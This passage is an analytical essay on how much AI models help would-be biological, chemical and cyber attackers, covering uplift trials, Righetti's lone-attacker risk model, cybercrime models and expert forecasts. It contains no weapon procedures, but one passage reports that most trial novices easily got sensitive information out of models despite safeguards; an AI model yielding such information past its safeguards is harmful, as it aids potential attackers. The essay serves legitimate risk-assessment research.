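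In the same month as the laboratory results, Zhang and colleagues reported a trial that found much larger uplift. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of test tasks. The novices did all the tasks on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Most of the models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

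Zhang and colleagues could compare novices with experts on four of the eight sets. On three of them, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. On many tasks, the AI models did better alone than when novices used them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

The critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17% with AI, so they still got most of the problems wrong. It adds that the one task that directly tested dangerous capabilities gave the noisiest results.

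The method was also less strict than in the laboratory trial. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI on successive tasks, in a fixed order, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience each worked in one condition, usually on a single task. A few participants found complete test questions online. In one virology exercise, everyone received the published paper behind the task, which probably reduced the measured uplift because the internet group no longer had to find it. None of these problems seems capable of producing a fourfold difference if AI had no real effect, and even the lower end of the interval, 2.63, is a large effect.

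### How both results can be right

The two intervals don't overlap, since the one from the laboratory ends at 2.62 and the one from the computer tasks begins at 2.63. But the trials measured different activities, so their estimates of the size of the effect can differ and both be correct.

Part of the contrast comes from using ratios. AI raised accuracy on the computer tasks from 5% to 17%, and success in cell culture from 55% to 69%. The absolute gains are similar, at about 12 and 14 percentage points, but the first rate more than tripled while the second rose by about a quarter. Cell culture was the most favourable laboratory task, so the comparison makes the laboratory results look better than they were overall, but it shows how much a low starting rate can inflate a ratio.

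A test question also requires only an answer, so a novice can score the point by copying what the model says without understanding it. According to Zhang and colleagues, many novices would have scored higher by interfering less. Laboratory work requires someone to put the answer into practice, notice when something looks wrong and know what to ask next.

The reanalysis adds a complication, because the models failed at a step in the laboratory trial that involved no laboratory work, where their skill at biology on a computer should have helped. A plausible reason, according to Hong and colleagues, is that experts write test questions in precise technical language and include everything the model needs. Beginners in the laboratory trial had to write their own questions, often without knowing which information mattered, and could not tell right answers from wrong ones. If newer models cope better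 with poorly written questions, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, this part of the gap may close even if beginners learn nothing.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws the usual conclusion that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. This was true in mid-2025, but it need not always hold, because some apparent physical obstacles turned out to have resulted from bad advice.

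### Newer trials

The largest trial since the middle of 2026 comes from Amazon. In July, Gupta and colleagues reported on 527 people with little relevant training who wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. One group used only the internet, a second used an unreleased AI model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. This design measures help with making a plan separately from help with improving one, and in at least one of the four fields the two moved in opposite directions. Specialists graded every plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI.

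Gupta and colleagues found what they call material uplift only for radiological plans, and the least uplift for biological ones. The specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of biological plans and 69% of chemical ones, but the plans in neither field improved enough to count as material uplift. After Amazon retrained the model and changed its filters, a second test showed no material uplift in any field.

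The standard for "enough to count" was strict. The improvement had to be at least a tenth of the scale, appear in both new and revised plans, and be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence the more comparisons a study makes. Vaccaro and colleagues say this correction can hide real risks in safety research. Because it guards against false alarms better than against missed dangers, Amazon's three negative findings are weaker evidence than its positive one.

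Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial with an up-to-date, post-AI baseline. Reflection, an AI company, asked twenty novices to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Ten used its new model, Beam, and the comparison group of ten used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. With groups this small, one unusual plan can shift a group's average a lot, and the trial could easily miss a modest difference between the models. Reflection acknowledges the small sample and the lack of laboratory work, and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

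RAND has also extended the method from biology to hacking in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

### People and models outside the trials

All of these trials measured volunteers over hours or weeks. The laboratory participants had at most 156 hours each, while a determined group can keep trying for months or years, as Aum did. After eight weeks, the AI group was further along at almost every step. With another two months, more of its members might have finished, or they might have stayed stuck at the same places.

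The volunteers also differed from attackers in their motives and circumstances. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for legal work in an equipped laboratory, and they didn't have to obtain materials, set up the laboratory or hide what they were doing. An attacker might work harder than a paid student, or might be less stable and less capable, so it is unclear whether to adjust the result up or down. Studying real misuse would help, and Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that links AI misuse to malicious activity online.

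Averages are a particular problem for rare attacks, because the danger may come from very few people. Suppose AI enables one novice in 1,000 to do something that no novice could do before. A group of 77 would include such a person less than 8% of the time. A trial would need about 3,000 people in its AI group to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Ability seems to have been unevenly spread in the laboratory trial too. If success at one core task had been unrelated to success at the others, the success rates for each task would imply that about 2% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group would complete all three. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, which suggests that a few capable people did well at all three. An average across all participants is weak evidence of how much AI helps these people.

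Experts are even harder to study, as Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, points out in an article for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial directly tested only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they previously could not do. Testing whether AI helps a team of specialists design something new would require recruiting scarce people, deciding what counts as success in original research and supervising dangerous work much more closely.

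Experts seem to benefit from AI on written tasks. In tests that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote protocols. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though no plan was fully workable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. According to the paper, experts mostly gain speed and breadth. A trial limited to novices may therefore exclude the people who would gain most in the laboratory.

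Trials also struggle to keep up with new models. METR counts four new leading models that appeared while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so the models it tested were already old when the results came out. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, using past trials to work out how scores relate to uplift. That would be quick and cheap, but establishing the relationship would take many more trials, and high test scores had already led people to expect too much of the models in the laboratory.

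Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies apply to each new model. If a trial found that a model helped novices more than expected, its developer could tighten the safeguards. He notes that this works only for releases that a company can reverse. For an open-weight model, the result would arrive after people had already downloaded the weights.

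## Converting uplift into a change in risk

If a trial shows that AI doubles the share of novices who complete a task, the risk of an attack may still rise by much less. Suppose 100 people can do the laboratory work for an attack without AI, and half of them would get through every other stage. AI enables another 100 people to do the same work, but they are less skilled, and only one in ten would get through the other stages. The number who could carry out the whole attack rises from 50 to 60, an increase of a fifth. If the ten newcomers are also half as likely as the original 50 to want to attack, the risk rises by only a tenth.

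Help at several stages, or more people trying, would have the opposite effect. To find out which effect is larger, an analyst has to quantify every stage and estimate how many people would attempt the attack.

### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, converts uplift into a change in risk for one threat model, a lone attacker who starts an epidemic. "Lone" covers groups of up to five people who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, so it excludes Aum Shinrikyo. An epidemic means more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a pathogen that spreads. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able today, so AI has the most room to make a difference.

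The model has six parameters:

- **A, actors:** the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try.
- **L, laboratory success:** the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, without interference from the police, given how long people of that kind would keep trying.
- **O, operational success:** the share of those people who would also succeed in the real world, where they have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, avoid detection and release the virus.
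- **R, radicalisation:** the share of able people who, in a given year, spend at least a month trying to start an epidemic.
- **E, escalation:** the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people.
- **D, deaths:** the number of people who die if it does.

The product A × L × O is the number of people able to carry out an attack. Multiplying by R gives the expected number of attacks a year, and multiplying by E gives the expected number of epidemics a year, which for numbers this small is practically the same as the annual probability of an epidemic. Multiplying by D gives expected deaths a year.

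### The baseline

Righetti divides the world's potential attackers into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in STEM (science, technology, engineering or mathematics), and everyone else. The table shows the product of his central estimates for each group.

| Baseline | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
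| L, laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | |
| O, operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% | |
| Able people | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 97,500 |
| R, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| Attacks per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0.0077 |
| E, escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% | |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.005% | 0.15% |

Biologists are a fifth of the people able to carry out an attack but account for about three-quarters of the risk, because Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to attempt one.

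The original's summary tables mislabel row O as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The chapter on the parameters gives the same figures as success rates and explains that biologists have the highest rate because they can offer more plausible reasons for their work. For the other two groups, the original gives a rate of 26% in that chapter's table, 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the running text.

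Righetti's headline figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each parameter from a range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The median results are 89,000 able people, a 0.15% chance of an epidemic per year, and 2,000 deaths a year. In 90% of runs, the yearly chance of an epidemic is between 0.02% and 1.4%, and yearly deaths are between 146 and 35,000.

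The table's figures are close to the first two medians but not the third. Righetti's central estimate for D is 2.5 million deaths, and 0.15% of that is about 3,800, almost double the reported 2,000. The two differ because 2.5 million is an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull well above the median. His range for D is 100,000 to 10 million, so the median would be about 1 million for a distribution of the type he uses. Multiplying 0.15% by 1 million gives 1,500, which is much closer to 2,000.

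Medians also don't add up across groups. Suppose each of two unrelated groups has a 60% chance of posing no risk and a 40% chance of posing a risk of 1%. The median for each group is zero. But there is only a 36% chance that both pose no risk, so the median for the total is 1%.

Righetti calls the 2,000 "expected deaths", but expected harm usually means the average over all the runs, including those with the most deaths. Fitting a skewed curve to his interval gives an average of roughly 9,000 deaths a year, and doing the same for his AI scenario gives several tens of thousands. A government comparing the cost of a defence with the lives it would save should use the averages.

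### The AI scenario

Righetti's main scenario supposes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory, averaging 7 out of 9. The control group in the first trial may use AI models from 2023 but nothing newer, so the baseline year is fixed.

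He then changes the parameters. Laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, doubles to 40% for biologists and reaches 1% for everyone else. He also doubles R for the two less expert groups, reasoning that more people will try something they expect to succeed at. He leaves O unchanged, even though one of the tests concerns operational planning. AI would help with operations, but the people it newly enables would be less capable on average, and he assumes that these two effects roughly cancel.

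| AI scenario | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, laboratory success | 40% | 11% | 1% | |
| Able people | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,131,000 |
| R, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | |
| Attacks per year | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.23% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.1% |

The simulated medians are 981,000 able people, a 1.05% chance of an epidemic per year (interval 0.15% to 13%), and 14,000 deaths a year (interval 1,200 to 305,000). The marginal risk is therefore about 0.9 percentage points, or 12,000 deaths a year. Righetti values these deaths at about $100 billion, a scale of loss that OpenAI defines as severe in its framework.

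The number of people able to attack grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because nearly all the people who gain this ability come from groups less inclined to attack. The biologists' share of those able to attack falls from a fifth to about 3%. By the central estimates, average willingness drops from 0.08 to 0.05 per million, even though Righetti has doubled the willingness estimate for everyone except the biologists.

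The operational success rate affects the AI scenario more than the baseline. If it were 50% for the two less expert groups, as in the running text, the baseline would rise to only 0.19%, but the AI scenario would reach almost 2%.

Active Site's laboratory trial is the nearest real counterpart to the first test. It found no significant benefit from AI but couldn't rule out a gain of about ten points. The trial may also suggest that Righetti's baseline of 1% for STEM graduates is too low, since 6.6% of participants without AI completed all the core tasks. The two figures measure different things, because the participants had a paid place in an equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, whereas Righetti's 1% includes people who would soon give up. But if more people can already succeed without AI than he thought, the absolute risk without AI is higher, and AI has less to add in relative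 terms.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing the central estimates a few at a time shows where the sevenfold increase comes from.

| Change from the baseline | Chance per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success doubles for STEM graduates, to 2% | 0.18% | 1.2 |
| It rises to 11% for STEM graduates | 0.47% | 3.0 |
| It also rises for the other two groups | 0.68% | 4.4 |
| R also doubles for everyone but biologists | 1.13% | 7.4 |

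Doubling the success rate of STEM graduates raises the total risk by only a fifth, because most of the baseline risk comes from biologists. Even the elevenfold increase in that rate that the imagined trial would measure only triples the risk. The rest of the total increase comes from Righetti's judgements about people outside the trial and about motives. Nearly half of the total increase depends on the assumption that AI makes people twice as willing, which no uplift trial tests.

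Righetti's own simulations are consistent with this. When he raises laboratory success to 10% for STEM graduates and changes nothing else, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If he instead raises only their willingness, to one person per million (about 33 times his central estimate), it stays below 33,000. Making both changes raises the median above 100,000.

Persistence also matters, but it enters the model only through L. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in one month, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The experts he surveyed thought a STEM graduate's chance of success rises from 0.8% after three months to 7% after twelve. He calculates that 85% of successes therefore come from people who keep going for at least six months. An AI system that helped only these people would change little, because there are so few of them. To raise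 the overall success rate much, it would have to make success feasible for people who give up after three to six months.

R and D are the most uncertain inputs, each with a hundredfold range. Only R affects the relative risk, since E and D are the same in both scenarios and cancel out. The two intervals can overlap heavily without casting doubt on the increase, because an error in D or E shifts both estimates by the same factor.

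In a second scenario, AI also helps find a more dangerous virus. Righetti raises E from 20% to 30% and D from 2.5 million to 10 million. The chance of an epidemic goes up only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. An assessment that tracked only the probability of an attack would miss most of the increase in deaths.

### What eleven reviewers thought

Righetti paid six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to read a draft and make their own estimates.

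| Medians, baseline to AI scenario | Righetti | All eleven reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% to 1.05% | 0.1% to 0.6% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 to 14,000 | 2,000 to 8,000 | 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Difference in deaths per year | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

Righetti describes the reviewers' medians as similar to his own, which is true relative to the width of everyone's ranges, but they differ more on marginal risk. The reviewers' medians imply 2,000 extra deaths a year, a sixth of his estimate, although they started from a higher baseline. Subtracting one median from another is crude, especially with six people, but their other answers also suggest a smaller increase than Righetti's. They expected the number of able people to grow from 75,000 to 350,000, less than half as fast as he did.

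The reviewers' comments help to explain this. One reviewer did not think AI would solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. Another thought the cost of equipment and materials would still limit the increase. Three decided against raising R, one of them because doing so seemed too speculative. Four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, while two thought they were more likely to. On several parameters, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

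The superforecasters' median for R was about three times Righetti's figure for STEM graduates. Both groups also thought that the chance of an epidemic depends on who makes the virus, whereas Righetti uses a 20% chance for everyone. If novices' viruses are less likely to spread, his estimate for the AI scenario is too high, because most of the added risk comes from novices.

The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates before making their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. In a larger forecasting survey, respondents who had not seen his estimates gave somewhat higher ones, though their question did not exclude laboratory accidents.

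### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that R is a guess. Righetti arrives at 0.03 per million for STEM graduates by comparing several weak sources. One estimate, about 0.01, comes from past plots in which the attacker might have chosen to cause an epidemic if that had been possible. Publicly listed plots against American presidents amount to about 0.1 per million Americans a year, which he uses as a rough comparison for how often people would try. Some forecasters gave answers as high as 100 per million, which he thought unreasonable. Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin in the United States, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

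One reply is that even a large error in R leaves the relative risk unchanged. If everyone is a tenth as willing as Righetti thinks, the risk in both scenarios falls to a tenth, so the increase is still sevenfold, but the marginal risk falls to about 1,200 deaths a year. This doesn't make the guess any better, but anyone who thinks the added danger is negligible because hardly anybody wants to start an epidemic can work out how few people that would have to be.

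Another objection to multiplying the probabilities of each step is that this describes an attacker who follows one plan and stops when a step fails, while real attackers look for another way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by treating some stages as a choice between routes. If an attacker can use either of two independent routes, with chances *p* and *q* of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

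Suppose two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 19%. If AI raises one route's chance to 50%, the combined chance rises to 55%, which is 2.9 times as high. With only that route in the model, the increase would be fivefold. Leaving out alternative routes therefore makes the absolute risk look too small and the relative effect of AI too large.

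Analysts can add known routes to a model, but nobody can list them all, and attackers may also switch weapons or respond to new defences. Righetti covers only one threat model and suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI as a whole. However, his figures also leave out any safeguards that developers or governments would add in response, which tends to make the estimate too high.

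The third objection is that errors multiply across the steps. For biologists, Righetti's ranges span a factor of 10 for A, 10 for L, 2.5 for O and 100 for R. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the range for the number of attacks would span a factor of 25,000. His simulated range spans a factor of 300, because when errors are independent, an overestimate at one step tends to offset an underestimate at another. This is a good reply if the errors are independent, but they may not be. Someone who thinks biology is harder than it is will probably be too optimistic about several steps at once.

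People who succeed at one task are also more likely to succeed at the others, as the laboratory trial suggested, so multiplying average success rates underestimates the chance of succeeding at all of them. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and defined O as the success rate among people who have already managed the laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues likewise define each step's probability as conditional on success at the earlier steps, which makes the multiplication valid in principle. But they admit that they ignore correlation between stages when they choose the numbers and use the same numbers for attackers of different skill.

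The reply to all three objections is that people who refuse to write down numbers still rely on them. An official who decides that a model is safe to release has judged that R, L and the rest are low enough, and nobody can check that judgement. Anterola and colleagues accept this reasoning for cyberattacks but conclude that the evidence on biology is too thin to support a common quantitative threshold for companies. I would not use Righetti's 1.05% as a legal limit either, because a threshold needs a defensible number, but a rough idea of which numbers matter is enough to decide what to study or defend first.

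### Cyberattacks: success, volume and targets

Cybercrime happens every day, so models of it have more data to draw on. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published nine models of different kinds of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

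AI can increase the total harm from attacks in three ways. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance of success, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims. Suppose 100 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000, for a total of $1 million. AI then raises the success rate to 3%, doubles the number of attempts and helps the criminals choose victims who lose $60,000 each. The total becomes $3.6 million. A test that measured only the success rate would have shown a 50% increase, while total losses rose by 260%.

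Murray and colleagues first estimate the damage done with little or no use of AI, based on past cases and reports on criminal activity. They then estimate how each factor would change if an AI model reached a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. For one of the nine scenarios, nine human experts made these estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants discuss their estimates and revise them. For the other eight, language models made the estimates in place of the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, explains how the researchers turn each expert's uncertainty into a range of values and combine the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation.

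In seven of the nine scenarios, the leading AI models of the time increased the estimated damage. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. When language models made the estimates, they often predicted less uplift than the human experts, and with more confidence, so using them to save time could bias the totals downwards.

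Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions, and part of their work is already out of date. They estimated that damage would be significantly higher still once AI could reliably do every task in the two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. By July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, models were solving about 93% of Cybench, though the best result on BountyBench was still about five of 47 tasks.

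Even cybercrime, with hundreds of thousands of reported cases a year, lacks a firm baseline. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. American victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A model that converts a ratio into dollars produces very different results depending on which of these figures it starts from.

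### Comparing time costs with willingness

Righetti estimates how many people could succeed and then how many of them would try. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from the people who try and ask how much time they are prepared to spend. Their formula for annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a success. The function *p(t)* is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how attackers' time budgets are distributed. The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many attackers would spend each amount of time. Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk with and without the AI system and subtract, so the result is a marginal risk.

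AI changes *p(t)* by letting people make the same progress in less time. Suppose ten attackers make an attempt each year. Eight give up after one month, and on average 1.5 continue for six months and 0.5 for a year. Without AI, the chance of success is zero within two months, 1% after six months, 10% after a year and 30% after two years. The expected number of successes without AI is therefore 1.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%, or 0.065 a year.

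If AI halves the time needed for everything, six months' work achieves what used to take a year, and a year's work achieves what used to take two. The expected number becomes 1.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30%, or 0.3 a year, more than four times the earlier figure. The eight who quit after a month still achieve nothing, so most attackers don't affect the result, as in Righetti's calculation of persistence.

The same equation can account for safeguards by treating the time needed to bypass them as lost. If bypassing them takes six months, the person with a year to spend has only six months left for AI-assisted work, and their chance falls back to 10%. The person with six months has no time left and does better without AI. The expected number returns to 0.065, so the marginal risk is zero even though the safeguards can be bypassed.

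Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions behind this and acknowledge that some are false, but say a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that AI changes only the time needed. An AI system that let someone do what no amount of unaided effort would achieve doesn't easily fit, because there is no unaided time to compare with. Another assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, but in Righetti's AI scenario nearly half of the increase comes from people who try only because AI has made success seem likely. A developer using the time-cost model could account for these people by raising *a* in the scenario with AI, but would have to guess by how much.

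## Estimating total risk from history and expert forecasts

To calculate total risk with a step-by-step model, researchers must guess how many people would attempt an attack. They can also estimate this total, the absolute risk, directly by counting how often such attacks have happened or by asking well-informed people how likely a catastrophe is. Neither method shows how much of the risk comes from AI unless the forecasters also estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if AI had some further ability.

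### The outside view and the inside view

The outside view starts with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, and at first leaves out whatever is special about the present. The inside view starts with a causal account of who might attack, what they would need and where they would fail. Righetti's model of lone attackers is an inside view. Forecasters usually combine the two by adjusting a base rate for the details of the case.

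Adjustments to a historical base rate can affect a forecast more than the base rate itself. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes how the teams estimated the chance, by 2100, of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. They most often started from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a chance of 20% or more by 2100. Most then lowered that estimate because of modern medicine, vaccines and disease surveillance. The median final forecast was 3.6% among superforecasters and 8.1% among specialists in biological risk.

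A base rate also depends on which past events count as similar. Freitas Groff (2023) tried several such reference classes on a different danger, human extinction caused by AI with general human-level abilities, and got starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Williams reports that participants in the tournament disagreed about whether to count suspected and attempted biological attacks, or even cases in which someone had no biological weapon but would have used one. Most counted only events that matched the question exactly, which gave them a base rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons.

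### Biological and chemical terrorism so far

Chemical attacks made up 0.19% of recorded terrorist incidents (292 of 156,772), according to *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015*. They killed an average of seven people each, or roughly 2,000 in total, and about one in eight involved only tear gas or mace.

Deaths per incident varied extremely widely. Attackers used nerve gas in about six of the 292 incidents. Those attacks killed an average of 224 people each and account for around two-thirds of all the deaths. Aum Shinrikyo's attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo killed fewer than 25 people in total, so a few other incidents must account for most of the nerve-gas deaths.

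Biological terrorism has killed far fewer people. *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, a blog post by oliviahelens, lists the main cases. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, the Rajneeshees' salmonella made 751 people ill, and Aum made about ten biological attacks, none of which is known to have killed anyone. States have killed many more people with biological weapons. Williams notes that forecasters usually counted Japan's use of them against China in the Second World War as an attack with at least 1,000 deaths. But nobody suspects that a biological weapon has ever killed 100,000 people.

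### How little fifty quiet years prove

If a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year, independent of earlier years, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with such a record. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Fifty years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 6% a year.

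| True risk per year | Chance of 50 quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 86% | about 1,000 |
| 1.5% | 47% | about 200 |
| 6% | 5% | about 50 |

The annual risk estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% come from a forecasting study of how much AI might raise the risk. Fifty years without a catastrophe are 1.8 times as likely at 0.3% a year as at 1.5%, which is only slight evidence for the lower figure. The four years since ChatGPT's release are even weaker evidence, because a risk of 1.5% a year would still have given a 94% chance of no catastrophe in that time.

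Getting a single estimate of *p* from 50 years with no attacks requires an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every value of *p* as equally likely at the start, gives (0 + 1)/(50 + 2), or 1.9% a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives 1.0%. From the same data, someone who already had good reason to think such attacks very rare would get a much lower estimate than either.

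### The largest event so far

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* that some well-known estimates of biological risk have very little support. He criticises the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

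Thorstad finds that each piece of Ord's evidence supports a weaker claim than his. Pathogens do escape from laboratories, but a thousand-page study of risky virus research, commissioned by the US government, modelled at most 80 million deaths, far short of extinction. The Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, yet a specialist Thorstad quotes concluded that they never produced one that would change the outcome of a battle. More people can now do advanced biology, but that doesn't show that any of them could end civilisation. Thorstad adds that most specialists are sceptical, so anyone who claims such a high risk should give a detailed argument for it.

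Sceptics have been making a similar complaint for twenty years. A Carnegie Endowment page (2006) summarises the arms-control researcher Milton Leitenberg's objections to the assumptions in official exercises. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, while the historical average was three. In the fifth round of transmission, one initial case leads to 243 new cases at the historical rate and 100,000 at the exercise's rate.

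Oliviahelens argues the opposite, citing the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that a small river looks enormous to someone who has never seen a larger one. People likewise assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen. In the 1930s, hardly anyone would have predicted that within a decade a single bomb would destroy a city. On this view, the small attacks of the past are a warning, because they show that some people want to attack and that they failed through incompetence, which they can overcome with help.

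The argument shows that a worse attack is possible, but not how likely it is. Its examples are also all surprises that did happen, and a fair test would include predicted disasters that never happened. Oliviahelens calls a major attack "closer to an inevitability" but is surprised that none has happened yet, which is a small reason to doubt that one is inevitable.

Both sides cite the Soviet bioweapons programme. Thorstad stresses that it did not produce a useful weapon, while oliviahelens stresses that it made 20 tons of liquid smallpox a year. Both can be true, because a pathogen that can't be aimed may be of little use to an army and still cause a pandemic. The programme's failure is therefore better evidence about battlefield weapons than about the threat from an attacker who doesn't care who dies.

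Thorstad doubted that 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would include one existential catastrophe. Two of his readers raised good objections. One replied that the relevant repeats are of pandemics in general, some of which would be far deadlier than Covid. Another pointed out that an estimate for this century has to cover the biology of 2085, about which there can't yet be direct evidence.

Even if Thorstad is right about extinction, moderate estimates of the risk of smaller catastrophes may still hold. Ord's figure comes to about 0.04% a year if the risk is constant. If the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 0.3% a year, about one such epidemic in seven would have to end civilisation for Ord's figure to be right. That looks far too high for the epidemics that people could cause today, so anyone who defends the figure has to expect much worse ones later in the century.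 The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.01%, and the specialists at 1%.

### What experts expected AI to change

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then again under 13 different assumptions about what AI could do.

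The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Estimates rose by similar amounts for some other AI abilities, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The institute then worked with SecureBio to check the first ability, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, according to the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second ability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. Other scenarios were much more demanding. In one, AI enabled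 10% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and in another it enabled 50% to do so. Nothing in the Active Site trial suggests that mid-2025 models came close to either.

It is tempting to conclude that the risk is now 1.5%. The experts' 0.3% was their forecast for the world as they expected it to be, including whatever progress in AI they foresaw. For one consistent forecaster, that figure has to be an average of the two possible worlds:

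0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*,

where *q* is the chance that AI has the ability by the date in the question and *r* is the risk if it doesn't. Even if *r* were zero, *q* could be no higher than 20%. A forecaster with these two numbers who then learned that AI had the ability should therefore move to 1.5%.

When the institute surveyed a new group later in 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists, the median for 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The new question also covered epidemics that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the figure higher, if anything. Some respondents may not have known about o3. Others may have decided that the test meant less after a model had passed it and nothing terrible had happened. A group's median also need not change the way one person's beliefs would. Whatever the reason, the 1.5% is better evidence of what experts had expected the test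 to mean than of the risk today.

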